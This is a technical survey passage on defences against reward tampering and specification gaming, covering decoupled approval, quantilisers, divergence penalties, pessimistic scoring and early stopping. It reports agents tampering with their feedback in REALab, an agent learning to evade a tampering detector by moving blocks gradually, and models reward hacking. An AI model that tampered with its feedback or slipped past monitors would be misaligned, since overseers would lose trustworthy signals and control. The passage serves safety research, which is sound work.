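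At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and sends the other to the overseer as a query. Training uses the overseer's rating to reinforce or discourage the query, and never applies it to the action the agent carried out.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering makes the next recorded rating 10 points too high, whatever the overseer is rating. The table shows the recorded rating in each case, and the average if the agent tampers half the time.

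| Action the overseer rates | Agent works | Agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the overseer rates the action the agent took. The only possible scores are then 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so training reinforces tampering. When the agent draws the action it takes and the action to be rated separately, working scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5. Both averages are 5 points too high, but the difference between them is still the correct 1.

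The general proof works the same way. Let δ(s,k) be the overseer's true approval of query k in state s, c the error that tampering adds, and π(k|s) the probability that the policy gives to k. A policy gradient method, which adjusts these probabilities directly, makes an average update proportional to

E[(δ(s,k) + c) · ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) · ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

The split is possible because c depends on the agent's action, which is independent of k. The final term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering.

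Uesato and colleagues also proved that in their Q-learning version, the differences between the learned action values converge to the differences in true approval, so the agent ends up ranking its actions as the overseer does. This version has to correct for querying some actions more often than others; otherwise it can converge on tampering.

The method's main attraction is that it works even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering. However, it rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that she knows the environment well enough for her ratings to reflect each action's long-run consequences, which is necessary because the agent optimises over a single step. The second is that tampering adds the same amount to every rating she could give at that moment. Some restriction on how tampering changes ratings is unavoidable, since no method could learn anything if tampering replaced every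 rating with the same number.

One of the paper's examples shows where the second assumption can fail. A personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction might make her more generous with all her ratings. That would fit the assumption, and decoupling would remove the incentive. But the assistant might also change her preferences so that simple rules could describe them. Her ratings would then rise more for some actions than for others, and the proof would no longer apply. Nor does the proof cover a persuasive proposal, which raises only its own rating. Decoupled approval therefore protects against an agent that corrupts all its overseer's ratings equally, but not against the planner that Turner describes, which looks for a particular action the overseer would overrate.

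The method also makes training noisier. In the example, each recorded rating is off by 0 or 10 points, while the difference that matters is 1 point. Even after 200 ratings of each action, the estimated difference would have a standard error of 0.5. The noise fades as the agent learns to tamper less.

Outcome training can't use the same method directly. An overseer can rate an action that the agent didn't take, but can observe its outcome only in a simulation.

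### Tests with feedback the agent can push around

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the current reward or rating. An agent can therefore change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

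The overseer was a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. It was not set up to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true value by more than 10 points. Results are averages over two training runs.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
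| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with true rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate is probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate and earned almost as much.

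Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the researchers replaced long-run rewards with approval and a one-step horizon. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they happened to meet a block on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for one, much like the one-step learner in the earlier camera example. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. But the overseer was unusually good, because it was a network that already had the value of every action. The experiment shows that decoupling can work with large neural networks, but not how well it would work with human ratings.

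The researchers also tried to stop tampering with a detector. They trained a network on labelled examples of tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when it gave a probability above 50 per cent. The detector missed no cases when tested on an agent that had learned to tamper without it. A new agent trained with the detector in place tampered in 84 per cent of episodes and got past the detector in 46 per cent. It learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. Training against the detector's score was enough to produce behaviour that the detector misjudged, so the agent may never have represented the detector or aimed to fool it.

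## Limiting how hard a planner optimises

When designers can't remove an evaluator's flaws, they can limit how hard the planner optimises against it. They can keep its choices close to a trusted baseline, lower the scores of unfamiliar plans, or stop the optimisation early. Each limit reduces performance somewhat, and works only if the designers already know something about the baseline or the evaluator's errors.

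### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a planner called a quantiliser. It needs a baseline that gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. At q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser. A planner can approximate q = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 candidates from the baseline and choosing at random among the best 100.

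Suppose each action a has a cost c(a) that the evaluator ignores and that is never negative. Let B(a) be the action's probability under the baseline and P(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop out, so P(a) is never more than B(a)/q. Therefore

expected cost = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's, however bad the evaluator is.

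Let the cost be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and let q be 0.01. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.0001, the quantiliser causes a disaster at most 1 per cent of the time. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.05, the limit on the probability of disaster is 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Disastrous actions could then make up the whole top 1 per cent. To guarantee a risk of at most 10 per cent with this baseline, q would have to be at least 0.5, which is close to plain imitation.

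Taylor also proved that a quantiliser gets the highest score of any strategy guaranteed to stay within the 100-fold limit on cost. A strategy that makes some action more than 100 times as likely as the baseline does will break the limit if that action carries all the cost. The best strategy within the limit is therefore to make the top-scoring actions 100 times as likely and drop the others, as a quantiliser does. *Explained simply quantilizers* concludes that the method makes sense when designers can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

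Best-of-100 sampling has the same 100-fold limit, but the limit for best-of-n rises with every extra candidate. In the earlier bug example, one candidate in 1,000 gets 10 undeserved points. A set of 10,000 contains about ten such candidates, and best-of-n almost always picks one of them. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the top 100, which includes those ten, so it picks one of them about 10 per cent of the time.

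### Where quantilisers fall short

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely to be safe. It leaves open where a trusted set of actions would come from. A language model that imitates people could supply one, but designers would have to watch it take about 30,000 actions without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its actions would be disastrous.

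A quantiliser also limits how often a planner takes excellent actions. A human would choose AlphaGo's move 37 one time in ten thousand, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 and human play as its baseline would play it at most 1 per cent of the time.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose an unusual trade is harmless on any single day but crashes the market if an agent makes it ten days in a row. If the baseline has an independent 1 per cent chance of making the trade each day, the chance of a crash is 10⁻²⁰. A quantiliser that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.01 might make the trade every time. Quantilising whole ten-day plans would restore the 100-fold limit, but good ten-day plans may be extremely rare under the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, which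 the market crash seems to violate.

A planner with modest aims might also build a maximiser to achieve them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) argues that a quantiliser will rarely do this if the baseline makes such delegation improbable, so safety again depends on the baseline.

The guarantee holds whether the evaluator scores actions or the states they lead to, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the evaluator works. But the baseline's harm must include everything that follows from an action, and no action's harm can be negative. Otherwise, the benefits of many ordinary actions can offset the harm of a few terrible ones in the baseline's average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if actions can have hidden benefits of up to c, the guarantee weakens by 99c at q = 0.01.

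Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, and an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three tasks, but they compared less favourably with plain imitation than the paper's abstract suggests. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

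### Penalties for leaving the baseline

A planner can also be free to leave the baseline at a price. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences commonly maximise

average score − β · KL

where KL is the divergence from the original model and β sets the price. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since this factor grows exponentially with the score, a single large error can overwhelm the penalty.

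The chi-squared divergence punishes large increases in probability much more heavily:

χ² = Σ P(x)²/B(x) − 1

If the planner maximises the average score minus (β/2) · χ², the factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a cut-off. The table shows the effect of these limits in the bug example, with β chosen to give similar results for the 10-point bug.

| Limit | Picks a bugged candidate, 10-point bug | Picks a bugged candidate, 20-point bug | True value of its other choices, 10-point bug |
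|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 13% | 96% | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 8% | 18% | 1.4 |

Doubling the error does not affect the quantiliser, roughly doubles the risk under the chi-squared penalty and defeats the KL penalty. When errors are heavy-tailed, there is always a larger one to find. In an earlier example, rare, enormous errors added only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence, but the same change has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

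Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works if error and true value are independent and both have light tails. True value can then rise without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that a fixed cap on the divergence would solve the heavy-tailed case. They expect that a system at the cap would make its rare hacks more extreme, which would raise its score without increasing the divergence, and would let its other answers get worse.

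With a chi-squared penalty, designers need to know less about the tails. If the evaluator's mean squared error on baseline answers is ε², its average error on the selected answers is at most ε√(1 + χ²), and designers can estimate ε by checking a sample. Huang and colleagues based their alternative to best-of-n on this penalty, but Sriraman and Block point out that in practice, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples. They propose penalising only the probability that exceeds M times the baseline's, and prove that performance then doesn't decline as the number of candidates grows. If that excess is zero, the limit is the same as for a quantiliser with q = 1/M.

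Designers must also decide what to compare with the baseline. A driver who steers slightly further left than usual at every moment hardly changes any single action, but soon leaves the road. A penalty on actions therefore suits an evaluator of single decisions better than an evaluator of states. For an evaluator of states, designers can penalise changes in how often the planner visits each state, as *Correlated Proxies* proposes. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails whether it compares actions or state visits.

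### Pessimistic scoring

These penalties discourage all unusual answers, including those the evaluator judges correctly. Pessimistic scoring instead lowers a candidate's score according to how unreliable that score seems to be:

score − λ · uncertainty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured uncertainty with a small network that learned to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so its error serves as the measure of uncertainty.

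In their experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a small reward model scored them. The researchers trained the uncertainty network only on answers to GSM8K questions, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best number of generated answers per question and with 512.

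| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Low uncertainty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, pessimism prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two sets, the planner did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. For one question, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the pessimistic score ranked it 996th. For another, the answer that the pessimistic score ranked first was short, correct and in the right format, and the reward model had ranked it 976th.

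A network that reproduced the reward model's activity more accurately gave a worse warning, apparently because it also reproduced that activity accurately on strange answers. Designers therefore can't assume that greater accuracy will improve the warning.

The method needs typical examples but no labels for them, although choosing a good λ requires some correct answers. In principle it can adjust scores for either states or decisions, if the examples are of the same kind, but the experiment tested only finished answers. Pessimism can't correct errors on familiar candidates, so it wouldn't help with an overseer who is impressed by confident language she hears every day.

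### Stopping before the true reward falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a flawed reward often helps at first and then does harm. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

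Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true return rises too. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and this change of direction may make the true return fall.

Suppose the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Their rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ · |R|

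where |R| is the gain per unit of distance when nothing is in the way. If the point moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its gain is |R| · cos φ. The true reward could be up to φ + θ away from the direction of movement. The true return is certain not to fall only while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is at least sin θ.

For example, let the proxy point north and let θ be 30 degrees, so training should stop when the gain falls below half its original rate. The point hits a wall and can continue only in a direction 70 degrees east of north, where the gain is 0.34 of its original rate. Continuing will lower the true return if the true reward points 30 degrees west of north, but raise it if the true reward points 30 degrees east of north. The designers can't tell which, so they stop and may lose reward.

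Across 30,400 results from tests on small simulated worlds, the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. In the other 80.7 per cent of cases, full optimisation did no harm, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. Karwowski and colleagues also report that the fall was less severe in short-sighted agents.

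The guarantee depends on θ, and if the designers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating θ may require expensive judgements of the true reward, and the frequencies are hard to calculate in large environments. The rule covers rewards for states and for actions, as long as training adds them up over a run. It doesn't directly apply to an evaluator that only ranks finished plans.

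Designers can use measurements to estimate how hard best-of-n should optimise. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to decide how strongly to select. They tune λ in soft best-of-n, which picks one of n answers at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). In one test, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5 per cent. Tuned selection earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates.

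According to their theorem, true value has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. This can't be right in general, because true value rises, falls and then rises slightly again in the version of the bug example where the bug is unrelated to value. A program that looks for a turning point could therefore settle on the low one. The method works for any evaluator of states or decisions, but it needs true scores that cover the rare answers strong selection would favour.

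### Whether a limit is worth its cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be cost-effective because it would restrict all of an agent's planning, not only the harmful part. It treats short training horizons, such as those in MONA, as a separate approach that needn't reduce performance on shorter tasks.

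Strong selection also doesn't always lead to more hacking. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that choose among several candidates at each turn of a task. A language model judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and no form of selection increased it significantly. The hacks included ending a program early to skip code that would have crashed, and in one task the model choosing among the candidates picked the shortcut. The judge may have missed subtler hacks, but a strict limit on selection would have prevented little hacking by these agents on these tasks.
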